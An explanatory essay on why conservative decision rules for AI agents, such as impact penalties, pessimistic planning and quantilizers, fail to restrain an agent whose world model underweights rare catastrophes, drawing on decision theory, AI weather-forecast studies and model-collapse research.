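# Why conservative action rules fail for agents that underweight low-probability outcomes

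## The agent, its safeguards and a worked example

A conservative action rule makes an artificial agent give up some expected reward to avoid harm that its designers did not specify. AI safety researchers have proposed several such rules, which deduct reward for large side effects, make the agent plan for the worst case, or keep its behavior close to what trusted people would do. Most of these rules measure danger using the agent's own estimates of each action's possible outcomes. Those estimates tend to be poorest for outcomes that are very unlikely and very bad, because the agent has seen few or none of them. The agent may then underweight such an outcome, giving it less influence on the choice than its true probability warrants. A rule that relies on the same estimates may fail to restrain the agent.

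### World model, policy, reward and expected value

The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a compression of the physical world's processes under limited computing power, and warns that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed body of training data. Prediction matters most for safety, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a probability distribution over what comes next, given the agent's present state and a candidate action. From here on, "world model" means the agent's probabilistic account of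 what follows from each action.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. Zhu defines it as a function that takes the task and everything the agent has observed and done so far, and returns a probability for each available action. The reward function gives each step a number that measures progress on the task. Designers usually supply this function, and Zhu says that designing a suitable one is an engineering problem in its own right. For example, a robot's reward may combine success at the task with time, energy use and safety.

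An action can have several outcomes, so the agent compares actions by their expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet on a fair coin that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, the usual objective is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. An agent that pursues this objective and follows no other rule is a plain expected-value maximiser.

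The true expected value of an action depends on the real probabilities, but the agent has only the probabilities in its world model. Wang and colleagues note that some agents query the model while they plan, whereas others learn a policy beforehand from experience simulated by the model. A policy learned this way can still reflect the model's errors, even if the agent never consults the model again.

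### Why designers want caution

A reward function covers only what its designers thought of. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that an objective about one aspect of the environment may amount to indifference about all the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for a very small gain on its task. According to *New paper*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor gave the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

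Smaller accidents of this type have already happened. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects several, including one in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept going, smearing them around the house. Designers can correct a reward function after such an incident, but Turner and colleagues point out that this is too late when the damage is irreversible, as when a factory robot breaks expensive equipment. This is why designers want agents that are careful even before anyone has told them what to avoid.

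The same wish appears in companies' guidance for deployed models. Anthropic asks its Claude models to prefer cautious actions, all else being equal, and to accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance, especially in novel or unclear situations. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its own guidance around five values, one of which is harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

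The reward and the world model can both be incomplete, and the two gaps need different remedies. The reward may omit something people care about. A self-driving car that minimises travel time has no reason to slow down for a puddle beside a pedestrian, even if it predicts the splash perfectly. The world model may omit something that can happen. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for gulls standing in the road. Users did want the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars' model didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider incomplete models inevitable in complex settings, and add that developers generally design and test for catastrophic failures before deployment. That is reassuring for failures that occur often enough for a test to catch them.

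Much of the work on conservative rules addresses the gap in the reward. How well the rules handle a gap in the world model is a separate question.

### Chance in the world and uncertainty about the model

An agent can be unsure what an action will lead to because the outcome is partly random, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Even someone who knows a die is fair can't predict the next roll. An agent can also have epistemic uncertainty, which means it is unsure which account of the world is right, for instance whether the die is fair or loaded.

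The formal framework in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) separates chance within a world model from uncertainty about which model is correct. Each model may include chance, and the agent assigns each model a weight, which it updates by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Even if the weights settle on a single model, any chance within that model remains.

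The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on which models are being considered. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which normally counts as chance, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than even odds. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that noise in one model can become explainable variation in a richer one. A hazard that looks like chance to the agent may therefore have a cause that its models are too coarse to include.

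Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses two regions and a hidden fair bit, 0 or 1. Each observation in the first region is a coin flip independent of the bit, while each observation in the second equals the bit. An agent that makes a million observations in only the first region remains exactly as uncertain about the second as it was at the start, even though one observation in the second would reveal the bit. An agent may therefore learn nothing about one action from long experience with another.

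The agent may also fail to recognize how little it knows. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same problem, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions disagree. Young proves that under one kind of training the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays fixed above zero. When the networks instead fit a fixed dataset exactly, the disagreement reflects the random numbers used to start training. In both cases the uncertainty estimate can be far too low, and an agent that trusted it would be overconfident, meaning that it would state less uncertainty about its predictions than their record of error justifies.

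### Four families of conservative rule

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when an action changes what the agent could achieve, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Turner and colleagues calculate the penalty from how much an action would raise or lower the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. They found that even randomly chosen goals could work.

A pessimistic agent considers many world models and follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models it finds credible. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the agent keeps just enough of its most probable models to cover a chosen share of its belief, say 95%, and ignores the rest.

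Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui set out worst-case planning in 2005. It allows for errors in an estimated model by guarding against every probability distribution within some tolerance of the estimate. These distributions form the ambiguity set. Related rules judge an action by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is its average result over a given fraction of cases, taken from the worst end.

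A quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It then samples from the best fraction q of those actions instead of taking the single best one. Taylor showed that when q is one tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base policy, however harm is distributed across the actions.

### Routine and Shortcut

An agent can choose between two actions, Routine and Shortcut. Routine gives +1 for certain. Shortcut gives +2 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 with probability 0.001. The true expected value of Shortcut is 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −8, so Routine is much better.

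Assume for now that the reward function counts the disaster at its full −10,000, so any mistake comes from the probabilities alone. If the agent's world model has deleted the disaster (given it probability zero or left it out), the agent values Shortcut at +2 and takes it. On average, this loses about 9 per decision compared with Routine. But the agent receives exactly the +2 it predicted in 999 cases out of 1,000, so its experience will seem to confirm the model for some time.

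Deletion is the extreme case. Perhaps more often, the model includes the disaster but gives it too low a probability. If that probability is p, the agent values Shortcut at 2(1 − p) − 10,000p = 2 − 10,002p. The other action is worth 1, so the agent is indifferent between the two at p = 1/10,002. A plain expected-value maximiser therefore avoids Shortcut only if its model gives the disaster a probability of more than about 1 in 10,000.

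The true probability is 1 in 1,000, so the agent can underestimate the disaster's probability by a factor of ten and still choose correctly. This factor, the tolerated underestimate, is the true probability of the bad outcome divided by the lowest modelled probability at which the rule still avoids the bad action.

| Modelled probability of disaster | Size of underestimate | Modelled value of Shortcut | Choice |
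|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | none | −8.00 | Routine |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5 times | 0.00 | Routine |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 times | just under 1 | Routine |
| 1 in 20,000 | 20 times | 1.50 | Shortcut |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 times | 1.90 | Shortcut |
| 0 | deletion | 2.00 | Shortcut |

The factor of ten is specific to this pair of actions. For a plain maximiser, the tolerated underestimate is roughly the true expected loss from the disaster (here 0.001 × 10,000 = 10) divided by Shortcut's extra reward when it goes well (here 1). If the loss from the disaster were 100,000, the agent could be wrong by a factor of about a hundred. If Shortcut's reward were 6 when it went well, the agent could be wrong by a factor of only two. Larger losses therefore give some protection against underestimation, but none if the model deletes the disaster, because a probability of zero times any loss is zero.

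Uncertainty about the model can produce the same error. Suppose the agent considers two world models. In one, Shortcut ends in disaster once in 1,000 times, and in the other it never does. A plain maximiser averages over the two, so if it gives the dangerous model weight w, its overall probability of disaster is w/1,000. That probability stays above the break-even point only if w is about 10% or more. An agent that is 95% sure of the harmless model will therefore take Shortcut, even though the dangerous model is correct and is one of the two it considers. A rule that treated the two models separately might do better with the same beliefs.

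The same calculation on the same two actions will show how large an underestimate each of the four families tolerates. A plain maximiser tolerates a factor of ten, so a rule improves on it only by tolerating more. A rule that avoided Shortcut even when the modelled probability was zero would tolerate any underestimate.

### The claim to test

We should expect no such rule among those that rely on the agent's own probabilities, because a safeguard computed from the agent's beliefs cannot respond to what those beliefs leave out. Suppose an agent applied Anthropic's preference for lower variance by calculation. The true results of Shortcut have a standard deviation of about 316. If the agent's model omits the disaster, Shortcut gives +2 every time and its standard deviation is zero, the same as Routine's. A preference for lower variance, however strong, then gives the agent no reason to choose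 Routine. Cohen and Hutter raise a related objection to worst-case planning, which is that it assumes approximate knowledge of the probabilities everywhere, and to gain that knowledge an agent would have to observe every failure state that the plan is meant to avoid.

Two of the families weaken the claim somewhat. Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a class of models so broad that some of them include an unprecedented event that ends reward forever. Its beliefs can therefore cover a hazard that nobody has described to it, though a practical system may not be able to hold so broad a class. Quantilization uses a base policy that may come from entirely outside the agent's world model. If that policy records the behaviour of people who seldom take Shortcut, the quantilizer will seldom take it either, provided q is not too small, even if its own model omits the disaster those people had in mind.

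## What it means to underweight a rare outcome

An agent can take Shortcut for several reasons, and its choices alone do not show which. Weighted correctly, the disaster lowers Shortcut's expected value by about 10. If the agent underweights the disaster so much that this reduction falls below about 1, it prefers Shortcut to Routine.

### Five conditions that look alike

The agent's world model may not include the disaster at all, perhaps because the training data contained no example of one. The agent then assigns it no probability, and the reduction is zero. Alternatively, the model may include the disaster but give it too low a probability. At 1 in 20,000, the reduction is only 0.5.

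An agent with the right probability can still underweight a rare outcome. Its decision rule may discard every outcome less likely than some cutoff, such as 1 in 500. Or its reward function may understate the loss, for example by recording −500 instead of −10,000, which again reduces the expected value by only 0.5. A twentyfold error in the loss therefore has practically the same effect as a twentyfold error in the probability.

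An overconfident agent, by contrast, may have the right estimate but error bars that are too narrow. A plain expected-value maximiser ignores error bars, so with an estimate of 1 in 1,000 it still chooses Routine. Narrow error bars cause problems when the estimate is right only on average. Suppose twenty actions all look like Shortcut, but one carries the 1-in-1,000 disaster and the other nineteen are safe. An estimate of 1 in 20,000 for each is then correct on average. Accurate error bars would run from zero to 1 in 1,000, and a planner that used the top of that range would value each action at −8 and refuse it. If the error bars stop at 1 in 16,000, the same planner values each action at about 1.37 and accepts it. Accepting is the better bet on average, but the agent no longer has a reason to find out which action is dangerous. Knowing that would raise its average result from 1.50 to 1.95.

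One simple way to add caution is to count every modelled loss ten times over. The table applies this to Shortcut.

| Condition | What the agent works with | Value of Shortcut | Value with losses counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster never conceived | +2 for certain | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Probability too low | 1 in 20,000, loss 10,000 | 1.50 | −3.00 |
| Error bars too narrow | 1 in 1,000, loss 10,000 | −8.00 | about −98 |
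| Small probabilities discarded | 1 in 1,000, treated as zero | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Loss undervalued | 1 in 1,000, loss 500 | 1.50 | −3.00 |

Extra caution compensates for an underestimated probability or an undervalued loss, as long as neither is set to zero. It has no effect if the disaster is missing from the model. It also fails if the decision rule discards the disaster for falling below a probability cutoff, but the designers can lower the cutoff because the model still contains the correct probability. If the error bars are too narrow, a fixed safety margin helps, but a margin computed from them will also be too small.

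Designers can also undervalue losses on purpose, by limiting how bad any outcome can be rated. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023) doubt that badness has such a limit, because each additional year of a bad life does not seem less bad than the one before.

### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers argue that a rational agent should discard very small probabilities. They are mostly worried about tiny chances of enormous gains.

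In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in the early eighteenth century, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then receives 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play, although three games in four pay $4 or less.

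*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) recounts a version by the philosopher Bradley Monton in which the prize is days of life, which avoids the common reply that money matters less the more of it one has. A person with 1,000 days left stakes 999 of them on a game that ends after at most 999 flips. The expected prize is also 999 days, so the stake looks fair, but the player has a seven in eight chance of being left with fewer than ten days to live.

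In Pascal's mugging, a case Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger controls the size of the prize. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses a version in which a man claims magical powers and promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for ten livres. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the man is honest, the offer is still worth a thousand happy days on average. If Pascal thinks the chance is lower, the man can promise more days. The argument requires that value has no upper limit, or a very high one.

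Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that agents should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who in a 1714 letter suggested neglecting such cases. In its simplest form, the agent drops every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and maximises expected value as usual.

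Refusing long shots also has a drawback, because an agent that discounts small probabilities must turn down some trades that look excellent. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, but after 50,000 swaps the chance of winning anything is below 1 in 10²¹. The person must either accept every swap, refuse one that looks excellent, or deny that a chain of improvements leads to something better.

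### From Nicolausian to tail discounting

Kosonen compares getting nothing for certain with a gamble that pays $1,000,000 with a probability below the discounting threshold and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble can't turn out worse and might turn out much better, but plain Nicolausian discounting treats the two as equal. Even sympathisers of the rule want to fix this flaw.

Beckstead and Thomas formulate a more careful version, tail discounting, though they do not endorse it. A result is in the bad tail if the chance of that result or anything worse is below the threshold, and in the good tail if the chance of that result or anything better is below it. The agent compares actions by their expected value outside both tails, and uses the tails only to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 500, the disaster is in Shortcut's bad tail, so the agent treats Shortcut as a guaranteed +2 and takes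 it.

Kosonen considers a similar gamble, which loses $1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise gains $10. The alternative is a certain $1. On average the gamble loses ten cents. She applies a related rule, stochastic discounting, which ignores a loss if the chance of losing at least that much is below a threshold. With a threshold of 2%, an agent with no money takes the gamble. But whether the rule ignores the loss can depend on how outcomes are measured. If the agent already has $2,000 and the rule looks at final wealth instead of gains and losses, the agent is certain to end up with at least $1,000, so the possible loss stays in the calculation and the agent declines.

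Tail discounting also makes agents extremely risk-seeking about losses when probabilities are near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, an agent would rather face any catastrophe at odds slightly below that than a stubbed toe at odds slightly above it. Beckstead and Thomas consider this untenable.

### Where to set the threshold

Proposed thresholds vary widely. According to Kosonen, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, the chance of some fifty tails in a row, which is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's. He thinks each person may choose their own.

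None of the three thresholds would exclude a 1 in 1,000 disaster if the agent estimated its probability correctly. But suppose the agent underestimates it, and Shortcut's disaster would cause a loss of 1,000,000. A plain maximiser could underestimate the probability by a factor of about 1,000 and still choose Routine. An agent using Buffon's threshold could underestimate it by at most a factor of ten, because it treats any modelled probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, however large the loss. Tail discounting at the same threshold reduces that limit to about five in the original Shortcut, because it always ignores the worst ten-thousandth of cases, and the modelled probability must therefore reach about 2 in 10,000 before the agent chooses Routine.

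Any exact threshold also looks arbitrary. If a gamble with a 0.00001 probability of success is too remote to consider, Beckstead and Thomas see little reason to take one at 0.000011 seriously. Defenders can answer that the threshold is vague, just as it is vague which long shots are objectionable. A vague threshold makes the boundary less abrupt but doesn't settle how to treat probabilities well below it.

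Barrington concentrates on that region, describing a clinician who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 and must choose between two vaccine doses, one with a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient and one with a 1-in-1-million chance. The clinician is indifferent between them. Tail discounting would break the tie in favour of the safer dose, but the clinician would still choose the riskier one if it were even slightly more convenient. Barrington also points out that an agent that ignores a possibility will refuse even excellent bets on it. By the same reasoning, an agent that had discarded Shortcut's disaster would give up nothing for a safeguard against it.

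### How to divide up the outcomes

An outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Barrington imagines two commanders who each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray. The first commander's stray missile would hit a building with 100 people inside. The second commander's missile has a 0.002 chance of hitting a building with 99 people inside and a 0.002 chance of hitting one with 101. Plain discounting with a threshold of 0.003 ignores both of the second missile's possible accidents, so it forbids the first test and allows the second, although the danger is practically the same.

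The same manipulation works on Shortcut. Suppose its disaster comes in twenty forms of slightly different severity, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. Under Buffon's threshold, Shortcut has a value of −8 if the agent treats the disaster as a single outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000, but +2 if it treats the twenty forms as separate outcomes, because it then ignores them all. A more detailed world model would therefore make the agent less careful.

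The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that the agent should merge neighbouring outcomes before it discounts any. Kosonen considers treating outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other, but this does not help the commanders, since 99 deaths are better than 101. Tail discounting works better because it adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one. In the Shortcut example, it removes only the worst two of the twenty forms and values the action at about −7. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, except where one of the removed outcomes is far worse than the rest.

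### Small risks that add up

An agent with a threshold of 1 in 500 can ignore Shortcut's disaster every time it makes the choice, because the chance of disaster in a single choice is only 0.1%. The chance of at least one disaster in n choices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is above the threshold after three choices. After 693 choices a disaster is more likely than not, and after 1,000 the chance is 63%. The expected total from taking Shortcut 1,000 times is about −8,000, compared with +1,000 from Routine.

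The same thing happens when a risk is spread over many people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet is quite likely to hit somebody.

Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith reply that agents should judge similar choices together. An agent that expected to face Shortcut three times would then compare the whole series with the threshold and refuse. This repairs the example, but the agent has to know how long the series is and which choices belong to it. That could be hard for an AI system that runs as many copies that don't observe each other's decisions. The reply may also leave little room for discounting. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer a policy of always maximising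 expected value.

Kosonen gives a case in which grouping choices doesn't help. The agent uses stochastic discounting with a threshold of 2% and holds a gamble that pays $1 in 98% of cases. In the other 2%, a coin flip decides between gaining $1 and losing $1,000,000. The overall chance of losing the million is 1%, so the agent ignores it. Someone then offers to let the agent take $0 instead of the coin flip if that 2% case arises. If it did arise, the agent would accept, because a 50% chance of losing the million is far above the threshold. Beforehand, however, it sees a 99% chance of $1 with the coin flip and only a 98% chance without it, so it pays a small fee to stop itself from accepting later.

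The agent could have kept the same gamble for free by turning the offer down, so it has paid to stop itself from being cautious later. It could avoid the fee by resolving in advance to decline. But then it might have to go through with a 50% chance of losing a million for the sake of one dollar, which Kosonen says no reasonable view recommends. Tail discounting has the same problem at a threshold of 1%.

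### Rounding down beliefs instead

Another defence applies the rounding to the agent's beliefs rather than to its decision rule. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that this sometimes justifies setting the probability to zero. Rethink Priorities thinks this version answers the objections better than a threshold in the decision rule does.

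Rounding a small probability down to zero seems a risky defence to build into a cautious agent, because it removes the outcome from every decision rule that uses the world model. If a decision rule ignores the outcome instead, the world model keeps the correct probability, and another safeguard could still use it. When the evidence is coarse, the true probability may also be higher than the best estimate, and underestimating it is the more worrying error when the possible loss is large.

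*Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint by Razdan that reports no experiments, applies a similar idea to AI agents. It proposes that an agent ignore any outcome less likely than a complete failure of its own reasoning, perhaps 1 in 10 billion. This is meant to protect the agent from strangers who promise absurd rewards they never have to deliver. A threshold this low would rarely affect an action like Shortcut unless the agent's estimate were already wrong by a factor of ten million. Razdan concedes that some grave risks may be even less likely, and leaves them to safety analyses separate from the agent's everyday decisions.

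### Quantile maximisation

An agent can also ignore tails without setting a threshold for negligible probabilities. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies agents that judge each action by one quantile of its possible results. For a fixed τ between 0 and 1, the agent finds each action's smallest result such that the chance of that result or worse is at least τ, then picks the action for which this result is highest. With τ = 0.5, it compares medians.

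Rostek derives the rule from five axioms. Under the central one, every action has a pivotal event, whose result determines how the agent ranks the action. The results of all other events can change by any amount without affecting the agent's preferences, as long as worse results stay worse than the pivotal one and better results stay better. This makes the rule robust to outliers, and it works even when outcomes can only be ranked, like school grades. It may also describe how people behave. *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* reports that people bid on the St. Petersburg gamble as if they were taking its median payoff.

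The same property makes the rule unsuitable for avoiding disasters. A median maximiser would take Shortcut even if the disaster happened 49 times in 100, whether the loss was 10,000 or 10 billion. The agent avoids Shortcut only if τ is no higher than the modelled probability of disaster. With τ = 0.05, the agent wrongly takes Shortcut even when its probabilities are correct. Rostek herself advises against using the rule where the spread of outcomes matters.

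Lowering τ makes the agent more careful. At τ = 0, the rule becomes maximin, which compares actions by their worst possible results. The agent then avoids Shortcut however much it underestimates the probability of the bad outcome, unless it sets that probability to zero. However, Rostek notes that such an agent would never drive a car or invest money.

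## How rare outcomes drop out of an agent's model, and why search finds the gaps

Agents usually learn probabilities from data, and limited data may contain no example of a rare outcome. If an agent tries Shortcut 1,000 times, the chance that it never sees the 1-in-1,000 disaster is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 100 trials, the chance is about 90%. The agent needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once, and each disaster brings a loss of 10,000.

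Suppose the agent takes the observed frequency as its estimate. After 1,000 trials, there is a 37% chance that it has seen no disasters and estimates their probability at zero. Otherwise it has seen at least one, estimates the probability at 1 in 1,000 or more, and chooses Routine. Across many such agents the estimates are correct on average, because the ones that are too high balance the ones that are zero. The high estimates don't make up for the losses, though, because an agent that saw three disasters makes the same choice as one with the correct estimate, while an agent that saw none takes Shortcut and loses about 9 per decision.

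An agent that has seen no disasters need not assign them a probability of zero. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible probability as equally likely at the start, the estimated chance of disaster after n safe trials is 1/(n + 2). An agent using this rule would refuse Shortcut until it had seen more than 10,000 safe trials in a row, and the chance of such a run is about 1 in 22,000. But the agent would also need 10,000 trials before it accepted a similar action that really was safe. It must also have already thought of the disaster, or it would not know what to count.

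### Planners that skip unlikely futures

Even a world model with the correct probability does not help if the planner never simulates the disaster. Many planners estimate an action's value by simulating it repeatedly and averaging the results. If the planner simulates 100 futures, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes Shortcut's disaster, in which case it values Shortcut at +2. An agent that runs 100 new simulations for every decision will therefore take Shortcut about nine times in ten. With 10,000 simulations, it would almost never make this mistake. An agent can run many more simulated trials than real ones, but the planner has to divide them among all the plans it compares, and a long plan has many points at which something rare can go wrong.

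Other planners use a technique called determinization to remove chance from the problem. They replace an action's possible outcomes with a single certain one, usually the most likely, and solve the simpler problem. FF-Replan, which Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan described in 2007, plans this way and makes a new plan whenever something unexpected happens. Shortcut's most likely outcome is +2, so a planner that kept only that outcome would choose Shortcut, as a median maximiser would.

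Another form of determinization keeps every outcome but treats each one as a separate action. The planner then chooses "Shortcut with success" over "Shortcut with disaster", as if it could control which one happens. Replanning after a surprise works well when the surprise does little damage, as when a robot drops a block and picks it up again, but it doesn't help after an irreversible loss.

Agents built on language models can also miss unlikely outcomes because of their sampling settings. A low temperature shifts probability from a model's unlikely outputs to its likely ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results so they sum to one, which turns 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in a million. If a language model simulated Shortcut and picked the outcome in a single draw, a plain maximiser that ran enough of these simulations would switch from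 Routine to Shortcut once the temperature fell below about 0.75. Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely outputs that together reach a chosen probability such as 95%, would remove the disaster from the simulations entirely.

### Models that predict the average

A learned model can lose a rare outcome by averaging it with more likely ones. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in weather forecasting. Developers train many AI weather models to minimise squared error, and the single forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible futures.

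Suppose a river normally stands at 1 metre but rises to 5 metres one day in 1,000, and the levee is 4 metres high. A model that forecasts the average level will predict 1.004 metres. A planner that receives only this forecast will expect no flood, even though the model has fitted its data perfectly.

Averaging causes a problem when the model averages the state of the world and the agent then works out the consequences of that average state. It does no harm if the model predicts reward directly, because Shortcut's average reward of −8 already includes the disaster.

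### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting provides some of the best recent tests of how learned models handle extremes, because forecasters can compare each prediction with what happened. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015 after removing every sample that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

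The retrained model failed on these storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast began with the storm weakening, and none reached Category 5 strength within five days. Across all 20 storms, no forecast reached the lowest air pressures observed, which are a measure of a cyclone's strength. When a forecast started from a storm that was already very strong, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in the training data. Sun and colleagues also trained a version with the same amount of data removed at random but the strong storms kept. It did about as well as the version trained on all the data, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the failure.

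Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the model trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather and weaker cyclones. It even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, and nothing in its forecasts indicated that they were unreliable.

The model could fill some gaps from related training data. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model forecast Category 5 storms there much better than a version trained without strong storms from any basin. In the Western Pacific, it matched the fully trained model on 3 of 13 storms. But the training data always included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, and these did not help, which Sun and colleagues attribute to differences in the physical processes behind the two kinds of storm. A model may therefore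 be able to infer a missing hazard from others that work in the same way, but not from those that only resemble it on one measurement.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found a milder problem in models trained on all the available data. They tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on heat, cold and wind that broke local records in 2018 and 2020. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. The underestimate grew with the margin by which a record was broken. The leading European physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths.

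Some of this shortfall comes from averaging, so it doesn't necessarily show that the models cannot extrapolate. All three AI models issue a single forecast close to the average. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026) that even a perfect forecast of the average will be too mild for cases selected because they turned out to be extreme. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based models tend to outperform AI models when the test includes only extremes that occurred, while AI models tend to do better when the score penalises false alarms more than misses.

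Newer AI systems forecast a range of futures and do considerably better. In Wessel and colleagues' study of record-breaking heat in 2022, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every future simulated by the main European physics-based system, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI systems. Such a miss does not prove that the outcome is absent from the model, since 50 simulations will usually contain no example of a 1-in-1,000 future. Overall, the two AI systems predicted records about as often as records occurred.

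Van Velthoven and colleagues also examined more extreme heat, which beat the old local record by at least two standard deviations. In two-day-ahead forecasts, two of the four AI systems they tested gave such heat, on average, about two-thirds of the probability it should have had, while the other two gave it more than twice as much. The physics-based system overestimated its probability about eightfold. An underestimate of a third is small compared with the factor of ten that a plain maximiser tolerates for Shortcut, but it is an average and may hide much larger errors in individual cases. It also rests on only 28 observations, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

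*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 41 cyclones from 2025. The best AI system located the storm better than the physics-based system for about 90% of them, but it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

These newer results count against the general claim that AI models can't forecast unprecedented weather. But they test deletion less severely than the FourCastNet experiment did, because none of them removed a type of storm from the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a record in one place may resemble weather from somewhere else in a global model's training data. The FourCastNet result is still the most direct evidence on the harder case, a hazard that doesn't closely resemble anything in the training data.

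### Training on model output

A model can also lose rare outcomes when it learns from the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse and find that the tails of the distribution disappear first. This happens mainly because each generation of models learns from a limited sample.

Suppose each new model learns about Shortcut from 1,000 examples generated by the previous one. The chance that the disaster has vanished from the model is about 37% after one generation, 53% after two, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Once it has vanished it cannot return, because no later model will generate an example of it. In the remaining runs the disaster's probability is too high, averaging about 6 in 1,000 after ten generations. The average over all the runs would still be 1 in 1,000, so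 it would not show that the disaster had vanished from most of them.

Sampling settings can speed this up. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that low temperatures and tight cutoffs prune rare events from the generated data. Synthetic samples also cover less of the tails as the number of variables grows, because the possible combinations multiply so quickly, according to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026). This matters for accidents that require several unusual conditions at once.

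Real data slows the process. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on generated text, the decline was minor if they kept 10% of the original data in each round. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that many predictions of catastrophic collapse rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard all their real data after each round. However, they consider the threat to the tails real. A model's performance on rare cases can get worse while its average performance stays stable.

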